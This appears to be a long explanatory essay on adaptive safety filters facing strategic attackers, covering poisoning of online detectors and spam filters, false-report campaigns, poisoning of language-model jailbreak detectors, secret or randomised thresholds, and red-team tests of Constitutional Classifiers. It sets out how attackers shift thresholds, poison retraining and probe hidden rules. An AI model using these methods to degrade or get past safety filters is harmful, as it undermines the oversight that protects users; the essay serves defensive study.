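Haghtalab and colleagues compare a learner's results with what it could get by leading, and delay helps it reach that level. In the regression examples of Zrnic and colleagues, the operator does at least as well by following. But following can hurt the seller in the price search. A seller who knew the buyer's value of 0.8 could lead by committing to a price just below it. If the buyer leads instead by refusing anything above 0.1, the seller has to settle for 0.1.

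Whether the operator should react quickly depends on what attackers have to do to lead. If they have to send fewer or milder messages, the operator also benefits and can react quickly. If they can lead by sending false signals, such as complaints about blocks they know were correct, a quick reaction rewards the deception. *Optimism as a Vulnerability* (2026) analyzes a leader who deceives a learning follower through ordinary moves alone, without tampering with the follower's data, but it doesn't claim that this benefits the leader in every game.

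Fraud detection shows the appeal and the risk of quick learning. Butler, Fan and Faloutsos (2026), in *FraudFox*, describe a system used at Amazon that gradually forgets old orders and gives extra weight to those near the line between passing an order and investigating it. They chose this weighting because fraudsters probe the system and cluster just below the line. In a synthetic test where a reliable fraud signal and a useless one suddenly swapped roles, the version that forgot old data recovered faster. But a patient fraudster could place honest orders near the line, and those would also get extra weight.

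The strongest argument for speed is the harm done during a delay. Suppose a filter handles 10,000 inputs a day, of which 100 are harmful, and a new way of rewording gets 40% of the harmful ones past it. A filter that responds within two hours lets about three harmful inputs through, while one that takes 50 days lets through 2,000. Automatic retraining can be slow too. *SHERLOCK* (2025), a paper on fraud control in online shopping, describes a system that retrains when a seven-day performance measure drops by 5% and then takes about another seven days to recover.

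Delaying filter updates does less harm when attacks change slowly. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) used real chatbot prompts from February to December 2023 to test detectors for jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a language model to produce content its safeguards are meant to prevent. At a false positive rate of 0.3% and with one week of initial training data, a detector that was never retrained caught 95.5% of jailbreaks. Retraining with correct labels raised this to 99.8%, whether weekly or monthly. When the detector used its own predictions as labels, it caught 97.3% with weekly retraining and 95.6% with monthly retraining.

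In this test, correct labels mattered more than speed, so an operator might do better to wait a few weeks for human reviewers. But Piet and colleagues assumed that attackers didn't adapt to the detector, and a fixed rule is more dangerous when they do. In *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning Framework for ESP Cheater Simulation* (2025), a simulated video-game cheater that trained against a fixed detector became steadily harder to detect.

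Fast updates also outdate what harmless senders know about the filter. A newsletter writer who has learned which words to avoid may have to relearn them after each update. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025) finds that when people learn from past experience instead of responding exactly to the current rule, the operator may never stop making mistakes, even if a perfect rule exists.

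Finally, attackers also influence the pace. Zrnic and colleagues assume that the agents adapt at a fixed rate, but note that both sides might compete for the role they prefer. If both wanted to lead, each might keep slowing down to make the other follow. Spammers can also get around a fast filter without adapting more often, by sending the whole week's mail in the two hours before it retrains. In the running example, this brings the total error back to about 0.56, as if the filter and the spammers adapted equally fast.

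## Can attackers push the threshold where they want it?

Attackers can try to poison a filter that retrains on its own traffic by sending messages chosen for their effect on its next version. How far this moves the threshold depends largely on how quickly old data loses its influence on the filter and what share of the new data the attackers supply.

### Dragging an average

Kloft and Laskov (2010) answered this question for a very simple detector in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*. The detector keeps a running average of past inputs and flags any new input further from the average than a fixed distance, called the radius. It adds each input it accepts to the average, so it can follow gradual changes in normal traffic. Security tools have used this method to spot unusual requests to web servers.

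Suppose a filter of this kind uses only scores. In the running example, harmless scores range evenly from 0 to 0.6, so their average is 0.3. If the filter passes anything up to 0.3 above the average, its threshold starts at 0.6. An attacker wants to deliver a message that scores 0.7. If the average covers 1,000 messages, a message that scores just under 0.6 raises both the average and the threshold by 0.0003, so the attacker's next message can score slightly higher. After about 333 such messages, the threshold reaches 0.7.

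When the detector uses many features, the attacker places each message on the straight line from the average to the target, just inside the edge of the accepted region. Kloft and Laskov proved that no other message moves the average further towards the target. The detector accepts only inputs within a certain radius of its average, and these messages are as far towards the target as that radius allows.

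The number of messages the attacker needs depends on whether the detector discards old data. If it started with *n* inputs and keeps everything, each new message counts slightly less than the one before, and a shift of *D* radii takes at least *n*(*e*ᴰ − 1) messages. If it keeps a fixed number *n* and drops one old input for each new one, every message counts equally and the same shift takes only *nD* messages. The table shows the case where *n* = 1,000 and the attacker sends all the new traffic.

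| Shift, in radii | Messages needed if the detector keeps everything | Messages needed if it keeps 1,000 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.18 | 197 | 180 |
| 1 | 1,718 | 1,000 |
| 3 | 19,086 | 3,000 |
| 5 | 147,413 | 5,000 |

Discarding old data makes a filter's threshold easier to move, and halving the window of data it keeps halves the attacker's work. But a long window hardly protects against small shifts, and a filter that keeps all its data also becomes slow to adapt to legitimate changes in traffic.

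Kloft and Laskov also tried dropping whichever old input was most similar to the new one, which should preserve more variety. In simulations, the number of messages an attacker needed still grew only linearly. With many features, a detector using this rule was even easier to move than one that gave every new input a fixed weight.

### When honest senders pull back

Real attackers share the traffic with honest senders, which limits them much more than the filter's memory does. Suppose attackers send a fraction *v* of the messages and have already moved the average by *D* radii. Each attack message moves it another 1/*n* of a radius. Honest messages are still centered on the original average, so each one pulls it back by an expected *D*/*n* radii. The two effects balance when *v* = (1 − *v*)*D*, so the expected shift cannot exceed *v*/(1 − *v*) radii.

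Attackers with 5% of the traffic can expect to shift the average by at most 0.053 radii, however long they continue. In the running example, that raises the threshold from 0.6 to 0.616. They would need 25% of the traffic to reach 0.7.

The window size doesn't affect this limit, but it determines how fast attackers approach it. With a 5% share and a window of 1,000, they get 95% of the way there after about 3,150 messages, including honest ones. With a window of 10,000, it takes ten times as many.

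A short window also makes it easier for an attacker to supply a large share of the training data. Suppose honest users send 500 messages an hour and an attacker sends 500 in a single hour. The attacker's messages make up half of the data if the window is one hour, but only 4% if it is a day.

The limit assumes that the detector keeps accepting honest inputs. In practice, as the accepted region moves, some honest inputs fall outside it on the side it is moving away from. Losing them helps the attacker because they would have pulled the average back most strongly. Kloft and Laskov therefore have the operator restore a safe version and temporarily switch off updates if the false positive rate exceeds a cap *a*. The expected shift is then at most (*v* + *a*(1 − *v*))/((1 − *v*)(1 − *a*)) radii. For a 5% share, this is 0.058 with a cap of 0.5% and 0.17 with a cap of 10%.

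In the running example, a rising threshold blocks no honest messages, so the original limit holds without a cap. But for the same reason, an operator who watches only for false positives would not notice the attack.

Kloft and Laskov tested the detector on 2,950 real web requests and 69 attacks of 20 types. When attackers controlled all the new traffic, they had to replace 0% to 35% of the detector's 250 stored requests before it accepted the attack. The attacks started only 0.06 to 0.18 radii outside the accepted region. According to the formula, attackers would need 5.5% to 15.2% of the traffic to get them accepted. The 15.2% prediction was for the attack that started furthest out. In a simulation of that attack, poisoning failed when attackers controlled 14% of the traffic and succeeded when they controlled 16%.

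Sending 15% of a busy website's requests would be expensive, as Kloft and Laskov point out, but sending the same share of a quiet site's requests could cost very little. The attacker in their study knew the detector's exact state at all times, so a real attacker might need to send a larger share.

### Making a spam filter useless

Averages are unusually hard to move because every honest input helps offset the attacker's. Many filters instead learn a separate weight for each word, and a few messages can change the weights of words that are rare in the training data. In 2008, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues exploited this weakness in SpamBayes, the filter with an "unsure" category between its two thresholds.

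The attacker could only send emails, all of which were correctly labelled as spam in the training data. But the emails contained huge numbers of ordinary words. After retraining, SpamBayes treated these words as signs of spam and began to misjudge legitimate mail that contained them.

Nelson and colleagues trained SpamBayes on sets of 10,000 messages drawn from a public collection of real email. Adding 101 attack emails, about 1% of the total, made the filter classify 36% of legitimate mail as spam or unsure. These emails used 90,000 common words from online discussion groups. The researchers judged that most users would then gain nothing from keeping the filter, and a spammer benefits if they switch it off. Attack emails that used an English dictionary of about 98,600 words did less damage because the dictionary lacked slang and common misspellings.

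The attack was larger than the 1% figure suggests. When attack emails made up 2% of the messages, they contained 6.4 times as many words as all the original mail. Limiting how many words each message contributes to training would have made this attack much harder.

A second attack aimed to block one particular future email, such as a competitor's bid for a contract. The attacker guessed some of the words the email would contain and sent spam that included them. When the attacker sent 300 emails and guessed 30% of the words correctly, SpamBayes changed its classification of 60% of the target emails. The experiment used only 20 targets, so the 60% figure is rough.

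Nelson and colleagues then tried two defences. The first tested each message for harm before adding it to the training data, by training small filters with and without it and comparing their mistakes on 50 other emails. Each email from the dictionary-style attacks made the filter misjudge at least 6.8 more legitimate emails on average, while no ordinary spam message caused more than 4.4 such errors. A cutoff between these values caught all of these attack emails and no ordinary spam. The defence failed against the attack on a single future email, because the damage didn't show up in the emails used for testing.

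The second defence was an adaptive threshold. Poisoning raised the scores of both spam and legitimate mail, so the researchers used half the training data to set new thresholds that might still separate them. This stopped SpamBayes from classifying any legitimate mail as spam, but poisoning had made the two sets of scores overlap, so the filter labelled almost all spam as unsure, even when attack emails made up only 1% of the training data.

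### Votes from hijacked accounts

Email providers also learn from their users. Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen explain in *The War Against Spam* that Gmail uses clicks on "Report Spam" and "Not Spam" to update senders' reputations, sometimes very quickly. They considered this speed necessary because a phishing campaign can change its source and content every hour.

But many users rarely or never click these buttons. If fewer than half the recipients report a new kind of spam, and the provider treats unreported messages as legitimate, most copies enter the training data with the wrong label. To reduce this problem, Google used several rules of thumb when choosing training messages.

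Attackers also have more influence when few users vote. Suppose a million honest users cast 10,000 votes a day, and a spammer has 5,000 hijacked accounts that each vote once. The spammer then controls 0.5% of the accounts but a third of the votes. If the votes moved a running average like the one in Kloft and Laskov's detector, the limit on the shift would be 0.5 radii instead of 0.005.

In *Spam or ham?*, Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues (2011) studied four months of votes at a large webmail provider and found that spammers used networks of hijacked accounts to vote "not spam" on incoming spam. The votes let them keep sending from the same network addresses for longer. The researchers' detection method identified 1.1 million accounts that might be compromised, with a false positive rate of 0.17%.

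The four large campaigns against Gmail in 2017 and 2018 used the same kind of false report. Bursztein attributed such attempts to some of the most advanced spammer groups and said Google saw them regularly. He didn't say how far any attempt moved the filter, so the campaigns are strong evidence that spammers think poisoning is worth trying, but not that it works against Gmail.

Attackers also use false reports to harm legitimate content. In 2017, users of the message board 4chan left thousands of one-star ratings to lower the ranking of CNN's app in Google's and Apple's stores. Bursztein also found a black-market post about using Google to take out a competitor. He advised designers to assume that people will abuse any feedback mechanism.

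### Guarding the training data

The first of Bursztein's countermeasures limits how many training examples each user can contribute, or gives each further report from the same user less weight. This works against small groups that report in bulk. If 50 accounts each send 100 false reports and other users send 10,000 honest ones, a third of the reports are false. A cap of two per account reduces this to about 1%. The cap does little against a spammer with thousands of hijacked accounts, who needs only one report from each.

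An operator can also compare each new model with the previous one before relying on it, for example by having both score the same live traffic while only the old one makes decisions. A large difference between their results may mean that something skewed the training data, though a real change in spam can also cause one.

This comparison can miss slow poisoning. In the running example, if the operator investigates only when the threshold moves by more than 0.003 in a week, an attacker with a large enough share of the traffic can still raise it from 0.6 to 0.7 in 34 weeks. Comparing the new model with one from several months ago would reveal the change sooner.

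Bursztein's third defence is a fixed set of known attacks and normal content that every new model must classify correctly before launch. Because the test doesn't change, small shifts can't accumulate unnoticed, at least for the kinds of content it includes. The test would probably miss an attack on one competitor's email, as Nelson and colleagues' first defence did. The operator also has to add new attacks to the test from time to time, without letting attackers influence which ones are chosen.

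Bursztein recommended never letting reports trigger a penalty directly, to protect legitimate content from false reports. The operator should first check whether the reports are genuine and combine them with other evidence. He also warned against assuming that a post's owner is responsible for fake likes on it, because attackers sometimes buy likes for innocent people's posts to get them penalized. These checks cause a delay, which can also discourage patient attackers, as in Haghtalab and colleagues' model.

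### Filters that retrain on jailbreaks

Operators of language models have a strong reason to retrain their filters. When Piet and colleagues left a detector unchanged for nine months, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%.

Piet and colleagues also retrained a detector on its own labels. This could poison the detector even without attackers, because each jailbreak it misses enters the training data as a harmless prompt. They found that this didn't happen, because jailbreaks changed slowly enough for the detector to keep up. But their test included no attackers trying to mislead it.

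*Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) tested deliberate poisoning of Rapid Response, a method that collects newly observed jailbreaks, uses a language model to write variants of each, and retrains a detector on the variants. According to the paper, Anthropic uses this method in its AI Safety Level 3 safeguards.

The simulated attacker could submit jailbreaks but couldn't change any labels or harmless training examples. Eighteen poisoned submissions were enough to affect 1% of a training set of 6,000. After retraining, the detector blocked up to 100% of harmless prompts in a format the attacker had chosen. In another test, the attacker targeted professional law, and the detector blocked 98% of harmless questions on that subject. Across five such tests, each targeting a different subject, it blocked an average of only 4.7% of questions on other subjects, which would make the problem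 harder to notice. The attacker could also create a weakness that later let through up to 96% of a set of harmful requests.

Kloft and Laskov's formula implies that an attacker who supplies 1% of the examples could move an average by only about 0.01 radii. That limit doesn't carry over to large classifiers, because they can learn a narrow rule from a few dozen examples while leaving most of their other decisions unchanged. The honest examples do little to correct the rule, because few of them concern the same kind of prompt.

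Huang and colleagues tested two defences. The first, a model that screened submissions, missed 10.3% of the poisoned ones and wrongly flagged 3.8% of the clean ones. At that miss rate, an attacker would need about 175 submissions to get 18 through, if the operator did nothing about the rejected ones. The second defence replaced the model that writes the variants with one hardened against manipulation, which cut false positives on law questions from 98% to 0%. The researchers expected a more adaptive attacker to get around both defences.

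The researchers conclude that such systems can't have fast adaptation, good generalization and robustness to poisoning all at once. Their experiments support this as a warning about current designs, but don't prove that no design could achieve all three. They ran the tests in a laboratory on openly available detectors, mainly Meta's Llama Guard 4, so the results don't show how well Anthropic's system would resist poisoning.

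### Waiting for more evidence

One way to slow poisoning is to require more evidence before a report changes the filter. *LiSA* (Kim, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter for AI agents that turns users' reports of its mistakes into general rules, and applies a rule only when there is enough evidence that it is reliable. The filter starts by treating every level of accuracy as equally likely, then makes a cautious estimate of the rule's accuracy based on how many later cases have supported or contradicted it. For example, if the estimate is the level that the true accuracy exceeds with 95% probability, and no cases contradict the rule, one supporting case gives an estimate of 0.22 and ten give 0.76.

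Kim and colleagues measured performance with the F1 score, which reflects both missed harm and false alarms and has a maximum of 1. With correct reports, the filter scored 0.962. When they reversed the labels on a random 20% of the reports, the filter scored 0.917, or 0.854 if it applied rules without waiting for enough evidence. A filter that ignored reports altogether scored 0.818.

These results come from simulated deployments with random errors, which tend to contradict each other, but a group of attackers could send many false reports that all support the same rule. The simulated users also reported only real mistakes by the filter, while real users could complain about correct decisions.

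Another option is to have people confirm a filter's misses before it is retrained. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a language-model filter that the security company Sangfor has updated this way since April 2026. When the filter misses a new kind of attack or harmful content, staff confirm the problem and prepare examples, which takes about two hours. An automated system then generates training data and retrains the filter. The whole process takes 16 to 24 hours. In two months, the automated system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats without further human help.

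Sangfor also keeps the data selected in earlier rounds and trains each version from the same base model, so it can discard a bad update completely. A new version must score at least 95 out of 100 on the new threat and no more than 5 points below the previous version on any earlier threat. Small losses could therefore add up over many rounds, but they didn't in the six rounds that Ming and colleagues report. The filter scored 96.65 on the first new threat when it learned to detect it, and 96.24 five rounds later.

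Ming and colleagues kept the human check because they believe it makes the process "hard to poison". How well it works depends on what the staff look for. The poisoned submissions in Huang and colleagues' experiment were still harmful requests, so a reviewer who checked only whether each request was harmful would have approved them. To catch them, the reviewer would also need to inspect the training examples the system generated from each one.

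## Does hiding or randomising the rule protect it?

A filter is easier to evade or poison when attackers know its rule, so many operators keep the rule secret. According to Pluralistic's *Content moderation is a security problem*, companies such as Facebook insist that publishing their moderation rules and detection methods would help people who want to harass or defraud their users. But Hardt and colleagues warned that secrecy "is not a robust solution", because information can leak and outsiders can often learn a classifier from its decisions (quoted in Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, 2021).

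An attacker needs about ten answers to find a single threshold. Harmless senders rarely run such a search, so they have to guess the threshold and may be slightly wrong.

### When senders guess wrong

Suppose the filter in the running example has a threshold of 0.4, and all senders can lower their scores by up to 0.2 but do so only as much as they think necessary. If everyone knows the threshold, all harmless inputs get through, along with the 20% of harmful inputs that started between 0.5 and 0.6.

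Now suppose the threshold is secret and everyone believes it is 0.42 when it is actually 0.40. The guess is wrong about only the 3.3% of harmless inputs that score between the two. But harmless senders who started between 0.42 and 0.60 now lower their scores to just below 0.42, so the filter blocks them too. In total, the 0.02 error causes the filter to block a third of harmless inputs.

Guessing too strict a threshold does much less damage. If everyone believes the threshold is 0.38, harmless senders with scores up to 0.58 lower them further than they need to and get through. Only those between 0.58 and 0.60 fail, because they think they can't reach the threshold and don't try.

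Ghalme and colleagues call the extra error from secrecy the "price of opacity". If *f* is the real rule and *f̂* is the rule people believe is in use, this equals err(*f*, *f̂*) − err(*f*, *f*), where the second term is the error when people know the rule. Ghalme and colleagues proved that every input affected by secrecy would pass under a public rule but fails under a secret one. Secrecy therefore reduces the error when those inputs are harmful and increases it when they are harmless.

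Secrecy must increase the error rate if it changes the outcome for more than twice as many inputs as the public rule gets wrong. For example, suppose a public rule gets 5% of inputs wrong and secrecy changes the outcome for 12%. Secrecy can correct at most the original 5%, so at least 7% are new mistakes, and the error rate rises by at least 2 percentage points.

### Loan applicants in the dark

Ghalme and colleagues measured the effect of hiding the rule, using 20,222 loan requests from Prosper, a peer-to-peer lending platform. They treated Prosper's risk grades as the correct answers and let simulated applicants change six features, such as the amount they asked for. The simulated lender used Hardt and colleagues' method. When applicants knew the rule, this method was about as accurate as an ordinary classifier when nobody changes their features, roughly 84%.

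When each applicant had to infer the rule from a few earlier decisions, accuracy was about 9 percentage points lower than under a public rule. When each applicant saw 4,096 decisions, it was still about 4 points lower. By then most applicants were moving in the right direction, but many stopped short of the boundary.

Applicants with the least information suffered most. When applicants had seen only a few decisions, roughly half of the creditworthy ones whom a public rule would have approved were denied loans. In one simulation, applicants learned from their contacts on Prosper's social network. One of them would have been approved if she had changed nothing, but the lender had turned down nearly all her contacts, so she changed her application and was denied.

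More examples don't always solve the problem. In a simpler simulation with one feature, people's guesses were almost exactly right after about 30 examples, yet the price levelled off at about 0.3. In a related test, the price was about 0.35 in roughly half the runs and zero in the others. One would expect this split if slightly lenient guesses cause nearly all the damage.

Hiding the rule sometimes helped. In a simulated population of two overlapping groups, it clearly reduced classification errors however many examples people saw. Ghalme and colleagues also assumed that the lender hides a rule designed for people who know it. A lender who could predict people's guesses about the hidden rule could train a better one.

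### Attackers and harmless senders know different things

The harm from hiding a safety filter's threshold depends on who has to guess it. The table again uses a threshold of 0.4, and in it, anyone who doesn't know the threshold believes it is 0.42.

| Who knows the threshold | Harmless inputs blocked | Harmful inputs passed | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0% | 20% | 0.200 |
| Nobody | 33.3% | 0% | 0.333 |
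| Only attackers | 33.3% | 20% | 0.533 |
| Only harmless senders | 0% | 0% | 0 |

An operator who hides the threshold hopes the filter is in the second row, but attackers who probe it move it to the third. Pluralistic's essay makes a similar argument about harassment, saying that committed trolls have time to find the limits of secret rules by trial and error, while their victims don't know what the rules are. The trolls can then behave just badly enough to avoid a penalty, goad a victim into breaking a rule, and report the victim. The essay gives no figures for how often this happens.

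Even if secrecy did keep attackers unsure of the rule, it could block many harmless inputs. Suppose 100 out of 10,000 inputs are harmful. Moving from the first row to the second stops 20 more harmful inputs but also blocks 3,300 more harmless ones. That is worthwhile only if one missed attack does more harm than 165 wrong blocks, which might be true of instructions that could help someone build a weapon, but hardly of ordinary spam. Ghalme and colleagues count all mistakes equally, so their measure can't show whether the extra blocking is worthwhile.

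Their model also has a fixed population in which each person acts once. Real attackers can try again, or give up if probing takes too much effort. Secrecy may therefore deter casual attackers, but the price of opacity does not include this benefit.

The effect of secrecy also depends on which rule the operator hides. A secret threshold of 0.5 would do as well as a public threshold of 0.3 to which everyone responds, if nobody could respond to the secret one. If only attackers discover it, it does far worse. Hiding a threshold of 0.3 only stops harmless senders from adjusting, because attackers can't get below it even if they know it.

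### Revealing part of the rule

The last row of the table suggests giving harmless senders information that attackers can't use. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues, 2024) studies when an operator can do this with one announcement to everyone. In its model, people share beliefs about which rule the operator might be using, and the operator can truthfully exclude some of the possibilities. For instance, a lender might say that it doesn't consider collateral. People then weigh their chances of acceptance against the cost of changing.

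In one of their examples, applicants' scores range evenly from 0 to 2, and only those with at least 1.9 are qualified. To an applicant, acceptance is worth raising a score by up to 1 point. The best public cutoff is 2, but everyone who starts at 1 or above will raise their score to reach it, so the rule is right only 55% of the time.

Suppose instead that the cutoff is still 2, but applicants think there is a 90% chance that it is 1.8. Unqualified applicants would have to climb 0.2 to get from 1.8 to 2, which isn't worth it because it would improve their chances by only 0.1. Qualified applicants need to climb at most 0.1 to reach 2, so they do, and the rule now classifies everyone correctly.

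In this example, applicants already hold the right beliefs, so the operator could get the same result by saying nothing. Partial disclosure does better than silence if applicants think a third cutoff is also possible. Suppose they give a 50% chance to a cutoff of 0.5, 45% to 1.8 and 5% to 2. Qualified applicants below 1.95 then no longer find the last step worthwhile, and accuracy falls to 97.5%. If the operator truthfully says that the cutoff isn't 0.5, accuracy returns to 100%.

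The operator has to know what people believe, and even then, Cohen and colleagues proved that finding the best announcement is NP-hard for arbitrary beliefs. The larger problem for a safety filter is that the example works only while unqualified people are 90% confident in a false belief. A student who applies once a year may never test that belief, but a spammer who aims for 1.8 and fails will aim for 2 with the next message.

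### Guessing from old rules

People can also guess a secret rule from earlier ones, as students do when universities publish past admission cutoffs. In *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, Shao, Xie and Yang assume that people respond to a weighted average of past rules, in which each rule's weight is multiplied by *g* every round. In the worst case, the operator then makes about 1/(1 − *g*) times as many mistakes as with a public rule, or about ten times as many when *g* is 0.9.

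This happens because people still give weight to old rules when they guess the current one. Suppose a deserving applicant can change an application in two ways, one that satisfied a long-standing old rule and one that satisfies the new rule. After *n* rounds, the new rule has a weight of 1 − *gⁿ* in the applicant's guess. It takes seven rounds for the new rule to outweigh the old one if *g* is 0.9, and 69 if *g* is 0.99. Until then, applicants keep choosing the wrong change and the operator keeps rejecting them, even if the new rule is perfect.

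Hiding the rule can also multiply the operator's mistakes by the number of different inputs that people can disguise as the same one. Under a public rule, someone who can't get accepted has no reason to change their features, so the operator sees their true features when it rejects them. Someone guessing at a hidden rule may change their features and still be rejected, in which case the operator sees only the changed features. If ten kinds of applicant can end up looking identical, the operator can't tell which kind it wrongly rejected, and may make about ten times as many mistakes before it finds the right rule.

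These results apply to operators who don't randomise, and assume that some candidate rule would make no mistakes if everyone knew it. A cautious method can keep the number of mistakes roughly proportional to the number of candidate rules, so the large multipliers matter only when there are many candidates.

Shao, Xie and Yang's main remedy is to update the rule less often. They keep each rule until it has made 12 mistakes if *g* is 0.9, or 111 if *g* is 0.99, which gives people's guesses time to catch up. This conflicts with the case for fast updates. A spammer who tests messages every day will probably notice a change sooner than a harmless sender who relies on what worked last month, so frequent secret updates may confuse harmless senders for longer than they confuse attackers.

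### Choosing the rule at random

An operator can also make the rule unpredictable by choosing it at random. Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio (2016), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification*, explain why a defender may have to. In their game, the defender chooses a classifier and the attacker chooses an attack, without seeing each other's choice. If the defender always used the same classifier, the attacker would pick the most rewarding attack that it passes. The defender would then want a classifier that catches that attack, and the attacker would want to switch again. In most cases of interest, no pair of fixed choices is stable.

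The solution is to randomise the threshold so that the defender detects the more rewarding attacks more often, by just enough to cancel out their extra reward. Suppose that three attacks are worth 1, 2 and 3 to an attacker, and that being detected reduces the attacker's payoff by 4. If the defender detects them 0%, 25% and 50% of the time respectively, each is worth 1 on average. The defender can achieve this by choosing randomly among three thresholds. It blocks the attacks worth 2 and 3 a quarter of the time, only the attack worth 3 another quarter of the time, and none of them the remaining half. For a suitable penalty on false alarms, this is an equilibrium.

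Dritsoula and colleagues proved that the defender needs only thresholds on the attacker's reward. With 20 possible attacks, that leaves 21 classifiers to choose from instead of about a million. The attacker's best strategy is largely to imitate normal behavior, but only among the patterns with the highest rewards.

In the model, attackers keep their reward even when the defender detects them. This assumption fits a malicious app that has already collected people's data by the time a store removes it. Dritsoula and colleagues say it doesn't fit spam, because a spammer gains nothing from a message that nobody sees.

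The game also has only one round, whereas a real attacker can keep trying. If a filter chooses a new threshold for every message and lets a particular attack through 5% of the time, the attacker fails 19 times on average for each success. That may be too many if the attacker loses an expensive account with each failure, but not if accounts are cheap.

The operator could instead choose a threshold at random once a day. Resending a message on the same day would achieve nothing, but an attacker could search for that day's threshold as if it were fixed. Choosing a new threshold for each message makes that search slower. However, the earlier calculations for unreliable answers suggest that with moderate randomness the attacker may only need a few times as many queries.

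Randomising the rule doesn't help in the running example, where attackers can always reword to lower their scores by the full 0.2 with no downside. It can deter them only if evading a stricter rule has some downside.

### The hidden safeguard in Claude Fable 5

Anthropic tried hiding a filter's decisions as well as its rule in Claude Fable 5, a language model released on June 9, 2026. The model had classifiers for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means training another model on Fable's answers. When one flagged a request, an older model answered it and the user got a notice. A fourth safeguard made Fable's answers to requests about developing frontier language models less effective, and users got no notice.

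Anthropic disclosed this in the model's 319-page system card and estimated that it would affect about 0.03% of traffic. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* (2026) points out that the launch announcement listed the other three categories but not this one. Researchers protested within hours. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that the company soon apologized for making "the wrong tradeoff" and agreed to make the safeguard visible.

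In a statement to developers on June 11, Anthropic said that a visible safeguard has to be robust because people can probe it, and that making it robust takes time. The company said it could aim an invisible safeguard more narrowly, which allowed it to launch quickly with "very few false positives". It warned that a visible safeguard would be easier to work around, and that keeping it robust would mean more false positives while the company improved its classifiers.

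Anthropic's revised *System Card* (2026) says that users now get a notice when the system sends their request to another model. Developers whose requests it blocks get a reason with a category. The company had prioritised robustness and coverage over precision to launch sooner.

The running example has the same trade-off, since the threshold that withstands rewording blocks three times as many harmless inputs as the one set without accounting for rewording. But Anthropic published no false positive rates for the two versions of its safeguard, so nobody outside the company can tell how the change affected them. A notice reveals much less than a published rule, because the user learns only that the classifier flagged one request.

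*Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* gives the best security argument for hiding the filter's decisions. Automated attacks improve by checking whether each attempt has failed, and a slightly worse answer is much harder to recognize than a refusal. But the essay also raises the question of why Anthropic didn't use this method for cybersecurity and biology, where misuse could be more dangerous.

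Its main objection is that users can't report false positives they don't know about, and such reports had helped Anthropic make earlier classifiers more precise. Without these reports, outsiders also might not notice if the company widened the safeguard's scope. Several safety researchers told the essay's author that they couldn't work out whether their own research would trigger the safeguard, and were reluctant to use Fable at all. A filter meant for 0.03% of traffic also affected people whose requests it might never have flagged. The price of opacity doesn't include such losses, because everyone in that model takes part whatever the operator reveals.

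Others objected to the restriction itself. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* accuses Anthropic of misleading its users and describes the safeguard as a way to protect the company's lead over competitors. A later note welcomes the change but says it doesn't fully repair the broken trust. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, also welcomes the change but wants Anthropic to drop this category of refusals entirely. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 the system card* is more sympathetic, calling the company's reasons legitimate but the original version a serious mistake.

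### The duty to give reasons

Social networks in the European Union can't usually hide their decisions in this way. Article 17 of the Digital Services Act requires platforms to give reasons for restricting a post that breaks the rules, even if they only show it to fewer people. This duty covers content that users store on a service, so it doesn't clearly extend to a chatbot's answers.

The required explanation is a partial disclosure because it names the rule but not the threshold. A harmless sender who used a forbidden phrase by accident can correct it. An attacker learns which policy to work around but still has to search for the threshold.

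The exemption for deceptive commercial content sent in bulk removes the duty to give reasons where they would be especially useful for probing. Without the exemption, a spammer with 1,000 accounts could collect 1,000 explanations. An attacker who harasses a single person is still entitled to reasons, because the exemption only covers bulk commercial content.

The exemption also depends on the filter's judgement, which may be wrong. If a platform mistakes an honest newsletter for bulk spam, it may send no explanation. The sender would have grounds to object, because the law exempts only content that really is deceptive. But they would first have to discover that the newsletter had been blocked.

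## What have attacks on language-model filters shown?

Companies train language models to refuse harmful requests, but people keep finding jailbreaks that get around this training. Many companies therefore run separate filters beside the model. These filters check the user's prompt, the model's answer or both, and some can stop an answer partway through. An attacker then has to get past both the model's refusals and the filter, and still end up with a useful answer.

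### The first Constitutional Classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) described the first version of a filter that Anthropic built mainly to block requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The filter is based on a "constitution", a plain-language list of the kinds of content to allow and block. The rules might allow recipes for mustard, for instance, but not for mustard gas. A language model writes many prompts and answers that fit each category, and two classifiers learn from these examples. One scores the user's prompt. The other rescores the answer after every token (a word or part of a word) and stops the answer once the score exceeds a threshold.

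Anthropic's staff can change such a filter by rewriting the constitution and generating new examples. They took the ordinary harmless examples from contractors instead of users, so nobody could shift this version just by using it, as an attacker could with Kloft and Laskov's detector. An operator who adds newly observed jailbreaks to the training data gives up some of that protection, as Huang and colleagues' poisoning experiments showed.

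Anthropic first invited 405 people to attack a prototype filter. Over two months, 183 of them took part actively, spending more than 3,000 hours by the company's estimate. They tried to get answers to ten forbidden questions and could earn up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single approach that works on nearly every question in a subject. Nobody got answers to all ten with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. One report seemed to succeed, but Anthropic found that a programming error had let through up to 128 more tokens after the classifier flagged an answer. The prototype was impractical, however, because it refused too many harmless requests.

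An improved version was then tested against 10,000 machine-written jailbreaks, which succeeded 86% of the time against the model alone and 4.4% of the time with the classifiers in place. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, an increase that could have been due to chance. They also increased the computation required by 23.7%.

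The third test was open to the public for a week in February 2025. Participants tried to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic's announcement, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), reports that 339 people got past at least one question and together spent about 3,700 hours trying. No one got through all eight questions in the first five days. Four participants did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

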